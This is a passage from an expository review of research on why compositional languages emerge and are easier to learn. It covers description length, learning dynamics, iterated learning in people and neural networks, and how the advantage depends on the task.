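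Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, go further and define compositionality itself by description length. Their main definition concerns the internal representations of networks and brains, but they also give a version for a fixed language:

$$C^L(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W^L)}$$

Z is the set of meanings, K(Z) is the length of their shortest description, and K(Z | W<sup>L</sup>) is the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the messages W<sup>L</sup>. In the 100-by-100 case, listing all 10,000 inputs in a random order takes about 118,500 bits. Someone who has the compositional messages in the same order needs only the dictionary, about 1,050 bits, so the score is about 113. Someone who has the messages of a typical holistic code needs a dictionary as long as the original list, so the score is about 1.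 A degenerate language also scores 1, because its single message doesn't help recover the inputs.

Unlike a plain count of bits, the definition therefore separates compositional languages from merely simple ones. The denominator is the information a receiver must acquire to decode the messages, so a more compositional language has, by definition, less to learn relative to what it can express. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a network trained by gradient descent learns fastest what has the shortest description.

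Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. The paper models a network as a learner that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and to correct the rule's predictions on the training data. The description of a rule stays the same length as examples are added, but the corrections get longer, so a complex rule that predicts better reduces the total only once there is enough data. They tested this on images of handwritten digits that a network could classify by shape, colour or a watermark. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched between these features in the order that the model predicts.

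The same calculation applies to languages, although their experiment did not involve them. Identifying one input out of 10,000 without a rule takes about 13 bits, so a 1,050-bit compositional rule shortens the total description after roughly 80 examples. A dictionary for a random code never does, because each entry takes about as many bits to store as it saves. On this account, a network that behaves like a compressor should find a compositional rule early in training but has no comparable shortcut for a holistic code.

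### What repetition does in gradient training

Gradient descent does not explicitly penalise long descriptions, so the preference for short ones must arise in some other way. In the four-object world, for example, suppose a network learns to produce each object's message from an input that represents colour and shape separately. Each training example adjusts the links from the object's colour and shape to favour the correct letter.

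In the compositional language, the first letter is a for blue objects and b for red ones. Training on the four objects pushes "blue" towards a twice and "red" towards b twice. It pushes "box" and "circle" once towards each letter, so those pushes cancel. As a result, the links between colour and the first letter grow, while those between shape and the first letter stay weak.

In the holistic language, the first letter is b for the blue box and the red circle, and a for the red box and the blue circle. "Blue" therefore gets one push towards b and one towards a, and so do "red", "box" and "circle", so the pushes cancel. The network can learn the first letter only by building internal features that respond to combinations of colour and shape, which takes longer. In the larger game, each attribute value gets about 90 pushes in each pass through the data. These pushes point towards the symbol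 that encodes the value in a compositional language, but in scattered directions in a random code.

Yi Ren, first author of the 2020 paper on neural iterated learning, develops this idea in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). Ren describes training as a set of forces on the network's predictions. Learning is fast when these forces align, meaning that an update on one example also raises the network's confidence in the correct answer for related examples, and slow when the updates conflict.

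To test whether simpler codes are quicker to learn, Ren trained a network on each of the 256 possible mappings from the four objects to two-symbol labels. Every run began from the same initial weights and used the same settings, so only the mapping differed. Ren measured speed by the area under the learning curve and calculated each mapping's coding length separately, by writing it as a small grammar and compressing the result. The main findings were:

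- Networks learned the compositional mappings faster than the holistic ones.
- They learned the four degenerate mappings fastest of all.
- Across all 256 mappings, learning speed correlated with coding length, with a coefficient above 0.65.

Ren also varied the inputs, architecture, loss function and optimiser, and reports that simpler mappings were faster to learn in most of these settings. Ren and Sutherland first presented this work in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (2024), where they conclude that compositional mappings are the simplest one-to-one mappings and that gradient descent usually has an intrinsic bias towards simple mappings.

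The design has an advantage over the 2020 correlations, because Ren chose the mappings and kept everything else fixed. Li and Bowling and Ren's 2020 team had also compared learning speeds on languages of known structure, but the thesis covers every possible language in its small world. Most of the main correlation, however, comes from the ambiguous mappings, which are both shorter and faster to learn because they express less. Only the comparison between compositional and holistic mappings bears on compositionality. Since one letter of every holistic mapping depends on both colour and shape, this comparison shows that networks learn a single attribute faster than a combination of two, as one would expect.

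Learning speed and description length are also mathematically linked. If a network is trained on each example once and predicts it before learning from it, the sum of its prediction errors, measured as log-loss, equals the number of bits needed to encode the data with the network's help. A network that learns quickly therefore compresses the data well, so measuring simplicity by learning speed would make the claim "simple languages are quick to learn" circular. Ren avoids this by calculating coding length without a network.

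#### An exact account in linear networks

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) derive the order of learning mathematically in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by weights, so the network can represent only linear mappings, but a formula can describe the course of its training. The mapping from meanings to messages splits into independent components, and a network with a hidden layer learns stronger components sooner.

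Jarvis and colleagues study datasets that mix compositional features, like colour, which many items share, with non-compositional features, each unique to one item. They prove that the strongest component always connects the compositional features of the meanings to those of the messages. For the eight-item dataset in their simulations, their formulas give strengths of about 1.94, 1.12 and 0.87 for the three kinds of component. The time a component takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its strength, so the network learns the compositional component about 1.7 times as fast as the next one.

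Their analysis also makes the counting argument exact. Ten binary features give 1,024 items. A learner can learn the mapping between compositional features from ten suitably different examples, but needs all 1,024 to learn the item-specific markers.

The proof suggests that the advantage doesn't lie wholly in the language, because the order of learning depends on the network having a hidden layer. In a network with a single layer of weights, learning speed depends only on the inputs, not on the structure of the messages. Even the deep network doesn't isolate the compositional features, because it still uses the unique markers to predict the compositional part of a message. This would hurt it on new items, though the reliance fades as the number of items grows. The model also differs from the communication game in that its messages are continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols.

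### People, recurrent networks and GPT-3.5

If the advantage comes from the structure of the language, it should appear in learners that work in very different ways. Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer (2021), in *What makes a language easy to learn?*, tested this first with people, in a preregistered study. They used ten small languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment while describing moving shapes to one another. A hundred new participants learned them, ten per language. People learned the more structured languages faster and more accurately, and extended them more systematically to new scenes. Learners of the same structured language also tended to invent the same labels for them, though they had never met.

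Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, gave the same ten languages to neural networks. Each language has labels for 23 scenes, each showing one of four shapes moving in some direction. The languages' structure scores, measured as topographic similarity with a Pearson correlation, range from 0.09 to 0.85. The same shape moving in two directions might be "kuim" and "goom" in an unstructured language, but "fest-ii" and "fest-ui" in a structured one, where "fest" stands for the shape.

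The three groups of learners worked as follows:

- The human data came from the 100 participants in the earlier study, who saw scenes with labels, guessed which scene a label described, and produced labels themselves, with feedback.
- Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks, 100 per language, from random weights. The networks went through the same three kinds of task for 100 rounds. They received the shape and the angle as six numbers and wrote labels one letter at a time.
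- GPT-3.5, a large language model from 2022, got the 23 scenes and labels as text in its prompt, followed by a scene without a label, and had to complete it. Its weights did not change.

Unlike the receivers in the 2020 test, these networks learned to produce a language as well as understand it, and their output layer had no attributes built in. But the attributes were still separate in the input.

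#### Memorisation

The recurrent networks eventually learned all ten languages nearly perfectly. Galke and colleagues rated the similarity between a network's labels and the correct ones from 0 to 1, and the structured languages scored higher on average. The supplement to the preprint, *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2024), shows how the size of this advantage changed. The last column gives the increase in similarity for each one-standard-deviation increase in structure score.

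| Training round | Average similarity to the correct labels | Gain from more structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 0.830 | 0.094 |
| 70 | 0.936 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.965 | 0.005 |

The advantage of compositional languages was small at first, peaked in the middle of training and had almost disappeared by the end. This fits the view that repeated parts speed up learning, since learners can eventually do almost as well by memorising when there are only 23 labels.

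When learners made mistakes, their labels were closer to the correct ones in structured languages. This held for people, who got 33 per cent of labels wrong, for the recurrent networks (14 per cent) and for GPT-3.5 (7 per cent). Part of this result is expected, because labels in structured languages share parts, so a learner that confuses two scenes will often still produce half of the right label. GPT-3.5's memorisation score is also unsurprising, because the right answer was in its prompt and it only had to copy it.

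#### Generalisation

People, recurrent networks and GPT-3.5 all labelled 13 new scenes more systematically when the language they had learned was more structured. For the recurrent networks, this advantage grew over training. Networks that had learned the same language also agreed more with one another, and with people, about what to call a new scene when that language was more structured. For example, in a structured language, people and GPT-3.5 called shape 3 moving at 360 degrees "muif-i", and a recurrent network called it "muif-a". For an unstructured language, the labels for one new scene were "kokoke", "seefe" and "tik-tik".

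The obvious objection is that learners of an unstructured language can hardly get a high generalisation score. New scenes have no correct labels, because the groups that invented the languages never named them. Galke and colleagues therefore score how well differences between the labels for new and known scenes match differences between the scenes themselves. If the known labels follow no pattern, a learner that reproduces them faithfully and invents another arbitrary label for a new scene gets a low score, even though it has made no mistake. The language's structure score uses almost the same formula, so some correlation between the two scores is built in.

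The result still shows that the networks use structure when a language has it. They could have learned all 23 labels of a structured language as unrelated strings and invented arbitrary ones for new scenes, but they didn't. The result does not show that they generalise less accurately from unstructured languages. Chaabouni and colleagues' held-out test did measure accuracy, because the frozen sender had a message for every held-out input.

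A second difficulty is that the languages differ in how much they express. Early in training, languages with moderate structure often had an advantage in both memorisation and generalisation. Galke and colleagues explain that some of these languages used one label for several scenes. One marked diagonal movement without distinguishing its direction. The supplement lists ambiguity of 9 to 35 per cent for the four languages with structure scores between 0.25 and 0.59, and none for the other six. There is less to learn in a language with fewer distinctions, which is also why degenerate mappings were learned quickly in Ren's experiment. A fair comparison can include only the six languages that express equally much, two of them unstructured and four with structure scores between 0.69 and 0.85.

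Ten languages is a small sample, and the statistics make it look larger. Galke and colleagues report a standard error of 0.001 for the memorisation advantage, but their analysis allows for random differences between networks and between scenes, not between languages. Training 100 networks on a language gives a precise estimate of how hard that language is, but little evidence of whether structure or some other difference between the languages makes it so.

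The study's best support for this view is the range of learners it tested. GPT-3.5 learned from its prompt without weight updates, so accumulated gradient updates can't directly explain its behaviour, and people don't learn by backpropagation either. All the learners were given data in which parts recur. Adults and GPT-3.5 had extensive prior exposure to human languages, which might have taught them to look for parts, but the recurrent networks started from random weights and showed the same pattern.

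### Evidence from other languages

Other experiments with people mostly agree, with exceptions. In *Systematic languages are easier to learn*, 80 adult English speakers learned miniature languages that ranged from random to fully systematic, and their average error was lower for more systematic languages. *It's not so simple*, a set of three large experiments with English and Mandarin speakers, found that more transparent links between form and meaning did not help with every kind of meaning. Regularity may matter less than the counting argument implies when the learner's first language already makes some distinctions easier to notice.

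For natural languages, Galke and colleagues reanalysed data from Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell, who had tested language models on inflecting unfamiliar words, as an English speaker might turn "wug" into "wugs". The more irregular the language, the less accurate the models were, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency* (2019), by Wu and colleagues, defines irregularity by how hard it is for a neural network to predict a word's form from the rest of the language. Networks will naturally do badly on unfamiliar words in languages whose forms are hard for networks to predict.

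Galke and colleagues also predict from their results that the languages of small communities should be harder for neural networks to learn, even apart from having less training data, because larger communities tend to have more structured languages. *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn* (2023) found the opposite tendency. In natural languages, either the link between community size and structure is weak, or the link between structure and ease of learning is weak, or other differences between the languages outweigh these effects.

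## The view that repeated transmission makes languages compositional

Even if compositional languages are easier to learn, networks won't necessarily end up using them. The recurrent networks in Galke and colleagues' study had memorised even the unstructured languages almost perfectly by round 100, so a sender and receiver that train together for long enough are under no lasting pressure to settle on a structured code. On the transmission view, ease of learning matters because languages pass from learner to learner. In iterated learning, each generation learns from the previous generation's output, so a small learning advantage can build up over many generations.

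### Kirby's simulations and the bottleneck

The linguist Simon Kirby simulated this process in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (2001). Each simulated agent learned from another agent's output and then produced output for others to learn from. The language started out unstructured and became structured, even though the model had no biological evolution and did not reward agents for communicating well.

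Kirby's *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017) reviews simulations of this kind built since the late 1990s. Some of the simulated learners were neural networks, some stored examples, and some searched for grammatical rules. With every type of learner, a random initial language became compositional as agents passed it on. In a simulation by Henry Brighton, the early languages had long, complicated descriptions and could not express every meaning, while the later ones had compact descriptions and could express them all.

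Kirby attributes compositionality to the transmission bottleneck. A child hears only a small part of what a language can express and has to reconstruct the rest. A word in a holistic language survives only if the learner hears it, whereas a rule survives if the learner hears a few examples, because the learner can then apply it to new meanings. Rules can start by accident, when a few random words resemble one another in a way that matches their meanings. A learner who picks up the pattern extends it to other meanings, so the next learner hears more evidence for it.

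The simulations develop compositionality faster when learners get less data, up to a limit. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, argue that compositionality is a language's adaptation to this scarcity, since a learner can infer the rules of a whole compositional language from a small sample. Linguists had usually treated the scarcity of data as a problem that children must overcome.

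### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested the idea on 80 university students. They told the students that they were learning an alien language, with written words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three colours, making one of three movements. The students formed eight chains of ten, and each chain worked as follows:

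1. A program gave every picture a random word of two to four syllables.
2. A participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words.
3. The participant then typed a word for all 27 pictures, including the 13 that had not appeared in training.
4. Those 27 answers became the language for the next participant, who studied a new random selection of about half of them.

The participants believed that they were copying the language as best they could. Many did not even notice that the test included new pictures.

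A holistic language has almost no chance of surviving this procedure. Even if the participants had perfect memory, a word would last to the end of the chain only if it appeared in all ten training sets, and the probability of that is (14/27)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.14 per cent. A fully compositional language has only nine parts, one for each shape, colour and movement, and a random set of 14 pictures would leave out one of the nine only about once in 700 draws.

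#### Without a filter

Four of the chains used only the procedure above. Successive participants made fewer errors in reproducing the previous participant's words, and some later ones reproduced all 27 correctly, although they had seen only about half of them. But the languages had become easier to learn by losing words. The four chains began with 27 different words each and ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4.

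The surviving words were systematically ambiguous. By the eighth generation of one chain, "tuge" meant anything moving horizontally and "poi" meant anything spiralling, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. All four chains stopped distinguishing colours, and one participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

#### With a filter

In the other four chains, Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguous words from the training data. If a participant had used the same word for several pictures, the program kept only one of those pictures in the next participant's training set. The participants did not know this, and their task was the same as before.

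After ten generations these languages had 16, 12, 12 and 23 words. Their errors also fell, by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 without the filter. By the ninth generation, every word in one chain's language combined a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for movement, except "renana", for a bouncing red circle.

Learning produced ambiguous languages without the filter and partly compositional ones with it. Kirby and colleagues argue that the participants can't have simply imposed the structure of their native language, since similar participants produced such different results. This shows that native language isn't the whole explanation, but all the participants were adults who already spoke a compositional language, which may have helped them find word parts once the filter was in place. Three of the four filtered chains also ended with far fewer words than pictures,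 so their languages were still quite ambiguous.

#### Two pressures

The filter stood in for communication, where ambiguous words cause misunderstandings. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith used simulations of rational learners and further laboratory experiments to study how structure arises. They argue that it comes from a trade-off between learning, which favours languages with short descriptions, and communication, which favours languages that distinguish between meanings. They also showed that the balance depends on the social setting.

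In the miniature world of boxes and circles, four languages are degenerate, meaning they use one message for everything. These have the shortest descriptions, and networks learn them fastest, so learning alone should lead to a degenerate language. Communication alone rules out every ambiguous language but does not favour any of the 24 unambiguous ones over the others, and 16 of those are holistic. Together, the two pressures favour the eight compositional languages, which are the easiest to learn of the 24.

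The original pairs in Chaabouni and colleagues' games faced only the second of these pressures, because they never had to teach their language to anyone.

A drawing experiment by Tamariz and Kirby, described in Kirby's 2017 review, isolates the pressure from learning. Participants copied an abstract drawing, and each copy went to the next participant. They made copying errors whether or not the original stayed in view. When it did, the drawings changed but remained as complex as before. When the experimenters removed it as soon as copying began, so that participants had to rely on memory, the drawings became steadily simpler, and the scanned images compressed to smaller files.

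### One sender and a succession of receivers

Li and Bowling tried a partial version of iterated learning with neural networks, in which they replaced the receivers but kept the sender. They used 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The sender described an object in two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the receiver picked it out from five candidates.

Their test with hand-made languages used the same objects. The compositional language had a topographic similarity of 1, and the 100 scrambled versions averaged 0.13. New receivers learned the compositional language much faster.

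Li and Bowling trained a sender with 50 receivers in turn, replacing the receiver with a newly initialised one every 6,000 training iterations. For comparison, they trained other senders with a single receiver for the same total of 300,000 iterations. Both kinds of sender ended with about 97 per cent success in the game. Averaged over 1,000 runs, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with the resets and fell to 0.51 without them. The languages also became easier to teach over the course of training with resets, and harder to teach without them.

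The effect is real but small, and the average language was far from fully compositional. However, one language from the reset runs reached a topographic similarity of 0.97, with a separate first symbol for every colour. The most structured language from the runs without resets reached 0.83.

#### Why larger populations helped less

Li and Bowling expected a population of receivers to strengthen the effect, because the sender would have to suit receivers at several stages of learning at once. They tested populations of two and ten, replacing one receiver at a time. Final topographic similarity instead fell from 0.59 with one receiver to 0.57 with two and about 0.56 with ten.

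They explain this by the bonus that training gives the sender for varying its choices. When a sender's only receiver is new, success drops to 20 per cent, the rate for random guessing among five candidates. The sender then earns little reward for its existing messages, so the bonus has more influence and the sender's choices become more random. It can then abandon old conventions and settle on others that the new receiver learns more quickly.

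With ten receivers, nine still understand the old language when the tenth is replaced. Average success falls only to about 82 per cent, so the sender has little reason to change. Two further results support this explanation. The sender's choices became much more random after resets in the small populations, but not in the staggered population of ten. When Li and Bowling replaced all ten receivers at the same time, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 again.

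New receivers therefore seem to help largely by disrupting a settled code. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus for varied choices, the effect of the resets was too small to show clearly. Ease of learning may still determine which code replaces the old one, but it apparently isn't enough to make agents abandon a code that works.

### Neural iterated learning

In Li and Bowling's experiment, the sender never learned the language from anyone else. Ren and colleagues built the full cycle, in which new senders learn from the output of old ones. They used 64 objects with two attributes of eight values each, and ran the cycle for 80 generations in their main experiments. Each generation goes through these steps:

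1. **Resetting.** A new sender and a new receiver start from random weights.
2. **Learning phase.** The sender trains on pairs of objects and messages that the previous sender produced, for a limited number of rounds. The receiver then plays the game with this sender, and only the receiver's weights change.
3. **Interacting phase.** The two networks play the game together and both learn from the rewards. Ambiguous messages often lead the receiver to the wrong object, so they earn less reward and tend to disappear.
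4. **Transmitting phase.** The sender produces messages for the objects, and these become the training data for the next generation's sender.

The learning phase creates pressure for simplicity, and the interacting phase creates pressure against ambiguity. Ren and colleagues tested the pressure against ambiguity by adding enough degenerate examples to make up more than half of the training data. The final languages were still far more structured than those of pairs that trained without resets.

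#### Why training must stop early

The bottleneck here is the limited time that Ren and colleagues' new sender has to learn the messages, although it can see messages for every object. In the human chains, the bottleneck was that the participants in 2008 saw only about half of the pictures.

Limiting the training time works because a sender learns regularities before exceptions. Suppose the stored messages for seven of the eight blue objects begin with "a" and the eighth begins with "f". During training, seven examples push the sender towards using "a" for blue and one pushes against it, so the sender will probably use "a" for all eight at first and learn the exception later. If training stops before then, the sender's language is more regular than its data, and the next generation never sees the exception.

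Jarvis and colleagues' analysis of linear networks has the same implication, because those networks learn the compositional component of a mapping first. Ren and colleagues also observed the effect directly when a sender learned a language with low topographic similarity. The topographic similarity of the sender's messages first rose above that of the data, then fell to match it.

Stopping too early is also a problem, because a sender that has learned almost nothing can't pass anything on. Ren and colleagues therefore varied the number of rounds that each sender spent on the stored messages:

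| Training rounds for each new sender | Game success, last ten generations | Topographic similarity, first ten generations | Topographic similarity, last ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 200 | 0.828 | 0.429 | 0.706 |
| 800 | 0.951 | 0.483 | 0.886 |
| 2,000 | 0.952 | 0.566 | 0.936 |
| 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.481 | 0.889 |
| 8,000 | 0.949 | 0.443 | 0.837 |

They call the best range, 1,000 to 2,000 rounds for the sender, the "interval of advantage". The method fails completely at 100 rounds, but at 8,000 it still produces a similarity of 0.837, compared with about 0.3 for pairs trained without resets. Training well past the best range therefore weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Perhaps even 8,000 rounds left a few exceptions unlearned, and losing a few in each generation would add up over 80 generations.

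Ren and colleagues show one final language from each method. The language formed without resets has a similarity of 0.23. In it, "db" stands for several different objects, and no position has a consistent meaning. The language formed with resets has a similarity of 0.93, and its first symbol gives the colour and its second gives the shape for 61 of the 64 objects. Two of the three exceptions are the yellow star and the red capsule, each of which has the message the rule would give the other.

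The method also worked when more messages were possible, which makes compositional languages a much smaller share of all possible languages. For two-symbol messages, topographic similarity over the last ten generations averaged 0.986 with a vocabulary of 8 symbols and 0.793 with a vocabulary of 72.

#### Which network to replace

Ren and colleagues also held some objects out of training and tested whether the final pairs of networks could communicate about them. They compared success rates on these objects when both networks, only one, or neither was replaced in each generation.

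| Replaced in each generation | 8 objects held out | 16 held out | 32 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| Receiver only | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| Sender only | 0.598 | 0.280 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.847 | 0.755 | 0.558 |

Every method reached at least 94 per cent accuracy on the objects the pairs had trained on, so the differences appear only on new objects. Replacing the receiver alone barely affected generalisation, while replacing the sender helped a lot. This fits the transmission account, since only the sender's messages pass to the next generation. It may also explain why Li and Bowling, who replaced only receivers, found only a small gain in structure.

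Replacing both networks worked better than replacing only the sender, so new receivers help. The benefit may be unrelated to transmission, since an old receiver may have adapted to the quirks of earlier senders, and resetting it erases that adaptation.

The two studies differ on what happens when a sender meets an untrained receiver. In Li and Bowling's game, this made languages more structured over time. Ren and colleagues found that when they skipped the receiver's training in the learning phase, the sender's language lost structure as soon as the two began to play together. The results may differ because Li and Bowling's sender had a mediocre code that it could improve by exploring, while Ren and colleagues' sender had just acquired a code that was more regular than its data, which random exploration could easily damage.

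Ren and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument that average topographic similarity should rise in every generation. They assume that a briefly trained sender is more regular than its data, that playing the game removes ambiguity without favouring or harming structure, and that the stored messages faithfully represent the sender's language. They acknowledge that the first assumption is not strictly guaranteed. The argument therefore shows how a learning advantage builds up over generations, but the evidence that the advantage exists comes from their experiments.

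### Transmission within a population

Cogswell and colleagues, in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, left out explicit teaching. In their game, one network sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and another has to find out two of those attributes. The networks take turns sending single symbols for two rounds. The researchers trained populations of five networks in each role, pairing them at random, and periodically replaced one network in each role with a new one. The new networks had to learn the existing language to earn any reward.

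They tested generalisation strictly, by holding out every object with certain pairs of attribute values, such as all the green dotted ones. Accuracy on the held-out objects rose from 13 per cent to 46 per cent in the best configuration. The results were similar whether they replaced the oldest networks, mostly the worst ones, or random ones.

Populations whose networks were never replaced also usually did better than single pairs, though the difference was not always significant, so some of the benefit comes from having several partners. The best results came when the vocabulary was tiny and the answering network could not remember its earlier replies. Cogswell and colleagues recognise that these conditions are extreme. Replacing networks improved the results under these conditions but did not remove the need for them.

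Staggered replacement worked here, although it had weakened the effect for Li and Bowling. One likely reason is that Cogswell and colleagues replaced networks in both roles. A new answering network has to learn to produce the language, which Li and Bowling's single sender never had to do.

Toquebiau and colleagues found a related effect in 2026 without replacing any agents. They compared populations in which each agent both sent and received messages with populations in which half the agents only sent and half only received. In a game with pictures of faces, two agents chose the same symbol for the same scene 83 per cent of the time in the two-way populations, but 14 per cent in the fixed-role populations. With fixed roles, each receiver learned every sender's separate language. The messages were single symbols, so the experiment shows how a shared language forms but not how it becomes compositional.

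### Building the pressures into training

In 2025, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues tried to build the pressures for simplicity and distinctness directly into training. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, the sender describes an image and the receiver reconstructs it. They added three things to this game:

- **Progressive decoding.** The receiver attempts a reconstruction after every symbol, not just at the end, and training counts the error of each attempt. This encourages the sender to make every symbol informative.
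- **Final-state imitation.** A new sender does not have to copy the old sender's messages. It only has to send messages from which the old receiver, now frozen, produces the same final reconstruction.
- **Pairwise distance maximisation.** While a new sender is learning, training encourages it to give different inputs very different messages. This counteracts the drift towards ambiguous languages.

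They tested the method on two sets of synthetic images. Shapes3D shows coloured objects in a room and varies six factors, such as the colour of the floor. MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object and varies seven. These are the average topographic similarities over ten runs:

| Training method | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, no generations | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| New senders copy the old sender's messages | 0.257 | 0.135 |
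| New senders match the final reconstruction | 0.283 | 0.156 |
| All three additions | 0.292 | 0.153 |

Ordinary iterated learning, in which new senders copy messages, made almost no difference here. The new methods did better, but their languages still had little of the structure that Ren and colleagues obtained with 64 objects. The inputs are also much harder, because the sender receives a compressed version of an image, and colour and shape are not neatly separate in that version.

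Elberg and colleagues say that final-state imitation works because it narrows the bottleneck between generations, and a new sender does get less information about the old messages. But they also argue mathematically that this training restricts the new sender less than copying would, because several different messages can lead to the same reconstruction. The improvement may therefore come partly from greater freedom to explore other codes, which was also what mattered in Li and Bowling's experiment.

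Despite such modest results, Galke and Raviv conclude in their review that periodically resetting networks is the most reliable way to get compositional languages.

### What transmission needs from the learner

A sceptic could say that iterated learning only brings out a preference that the learners had all along. Kirby takes this objection seriously, because it is hard to tell what a particular neural network or rule-learning program has built into it. Griffiths and Kalish made the learner's preference explicit by modelling learners with Bayes' rule:

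$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here h is a possible language and d is the data the learner has heard. The prior, P(h), is how probable the learner considers the language before hearing any data. The learner combines it with P(d | h), which measures how well the language explains the data. The result is the posterior, P(h | d), which is how probable the learner considers the language after hearing the data.

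Suppose speakers pass down either a regular or an irregular language over many generations. Each learner hears two sentences from the previous speaker, and one sentence in ten sounds like the other language. The learner then adopts whichever language has the higher posterior probability.

If the two sentences agree, the learner follows them. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced and the prior decides, so a prior of just 51 per cent for the regular language is enough to tip the choice. A learner with a regular teacher switches to the irregular language only if both sentences are misleading, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A learner with an irregular teacher switches to the regular language if at least one sentence is misleading, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. In the long run, the share of regular speakers is

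$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.01} = 0.95$$

A preference of 51 per cent therefore becomes a majority of 95 per cent. A preference of 90 per cent would give the same majority, because two irregular sentences would still outweigh it. But if the prior is exactly 50 per cent and the learner breaks ties at random, the two languages end up equally common. In a fuller model of regular and irregular word forms, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths also found that the existence of a preference mattered but its strength did not. Regularity in their model increased as learners received less data.

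This amplification depends on how learners choose a language. If each learner samples a language from its posterior distribution, each language's long-run share equals its prior probability. Transmission then does not amplify a 51 per cent preference, however many generations pass.

For neural networks, preferring a code means learning it sooner than others. The transmission view therefore needs the previous view, or something like it, to explain why compositional codes are learned first. Without that difference in speed, stopping training early would not make a sender more regular than its data. This would be the case for Jarvis and colleagues' network with a single layer of weights, where learning speed does not depend on the structure of the messages. *Learning biases and language evolution* likewise attributes compositional structure to the combination of limited data and learners' biases.

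Transmission also amplifies whatever preference learners have, even if that preference isn't for compositional codes. The unfiltered human chains ended with only two to five words for 27 pictures. In networks, the preference may vary with the architecture, the inputs and the task. Iterated learning has failed to produce compositional codes in at least one neural experiment.

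## The view that the advantage depends on the task, the input and the learner

Transmission amplifies whatever learners find easiest, so it matters whether compositional codes are the easiest for every learner and every purpose. Kharitonov and Baroni, who also co-wrote the 2020 study of new learners, argue that they aren't. How quickly a receiver learns a language, and how well it generalises, depend partly on what it has to do with the message, although researchers tend to treat compositionality as a property of the language alone. Kharitonov and Baroni write that, apart from the task, "there is nothing special about a language being (naïvely) compositional".

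### Two codes and three tasks

In their main experiment, Kharitonov and Baroni programmed a sender with one of two fixed codes, instead of letting it invent its own, and trained a new receiver on its messages. Each input has two attributes with 31 possible values each, and each message has two symbols from a vocabulary of 31, so both codes use all 961 possible messages.

The compositional code sends the attributes as they are, so input (5, 3) becomes message (5, 3). The entangled code sends their difference and then their sum:

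$$m_1 = i_1 - i_2 \pmod{31}, \qquad m_2 = i_1 + i_2 \pmod{31}$$

"Mod 31" means that counting starts again at 0 after 30. Input (5, 3) becomes the message (2, 8), which the receiver decodes by taking half the sum of the two symbols, (2 + 8)/2 = 5, and half their difference, (8 − 2)/2 = 3. Input (20, 15) becomes (5, 4), because 35 wraps to 4. These symbols add up to 9, which is odd, so the receiver adds 31 before halving, and 40/2 gives 20. This works only because 31 is odd. With 30 values, (5, 3) and (20, 18) would share the message (2, 8).

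A single symbol of the entangled code carries no information about either attribute. If the first symbol is 2, the first attribute could still have any of its 31 values. The code therefore scores 0 on positional disentanglement, and its topographic similarity is −0.07, about the same as that of an arbitrary lookup table.

Receivers had one of three tasks. One was to recover the two original attributes. Another was to output their difference and sum, which are the values that the entangled code sends. The third was to output two other mixtures of the attributes, also modulo 31, that neither code provides directly. Kharitonov and Baroni held out a random fifth of the inputs and ran each combination 20 times. These are the averages for LSTM receivers:

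| What the receiver must output | Epochs to learn, compositional code | Epochs to learn, entangled code | Held-out accuracy, compositional code | Held-out accuracy, entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original attributes | 5.3 | 20.1 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Two other mixtures | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the task changes from the original attributes to their difference and sum, each code performs almost exactly as the other did before. On the other mixtures, both codes are slow to learn and neither generalises at all. GRU receivers show the same pattern, with larger gaps between the codes.

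The symmetry is less surprising from the receiver's side, because a receiver is given only symbols and correct answers, never the sender's input. With the compositional code and the difference-and-sum task, it has to turn two symbols into their difference and their sum. With the entangled code and the original-attributes task, it has to turn them into half their sum and half their difference. Halving modulo 31 only renames the 31 possible answers, so the two problems are equivalent, and LSTMs took 20.1 epochs on both. A receiver learns the mapping from messages to answers, which depends on the task as much as on the language.

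### When mixing does no harm

Another experiment by Kharitonov and Baroni shows that a code can be easy even when its symbols don't each give one answer. The inputs are points in a circle, and the receiver has to recover a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. One code sends the two coordinates, each rounded to one of 100 steps. The other does the same after rotating the plane by 45 degrees, so each number it sends depends on both original coordinates. For example, the point (0.6, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.28, 0.57).

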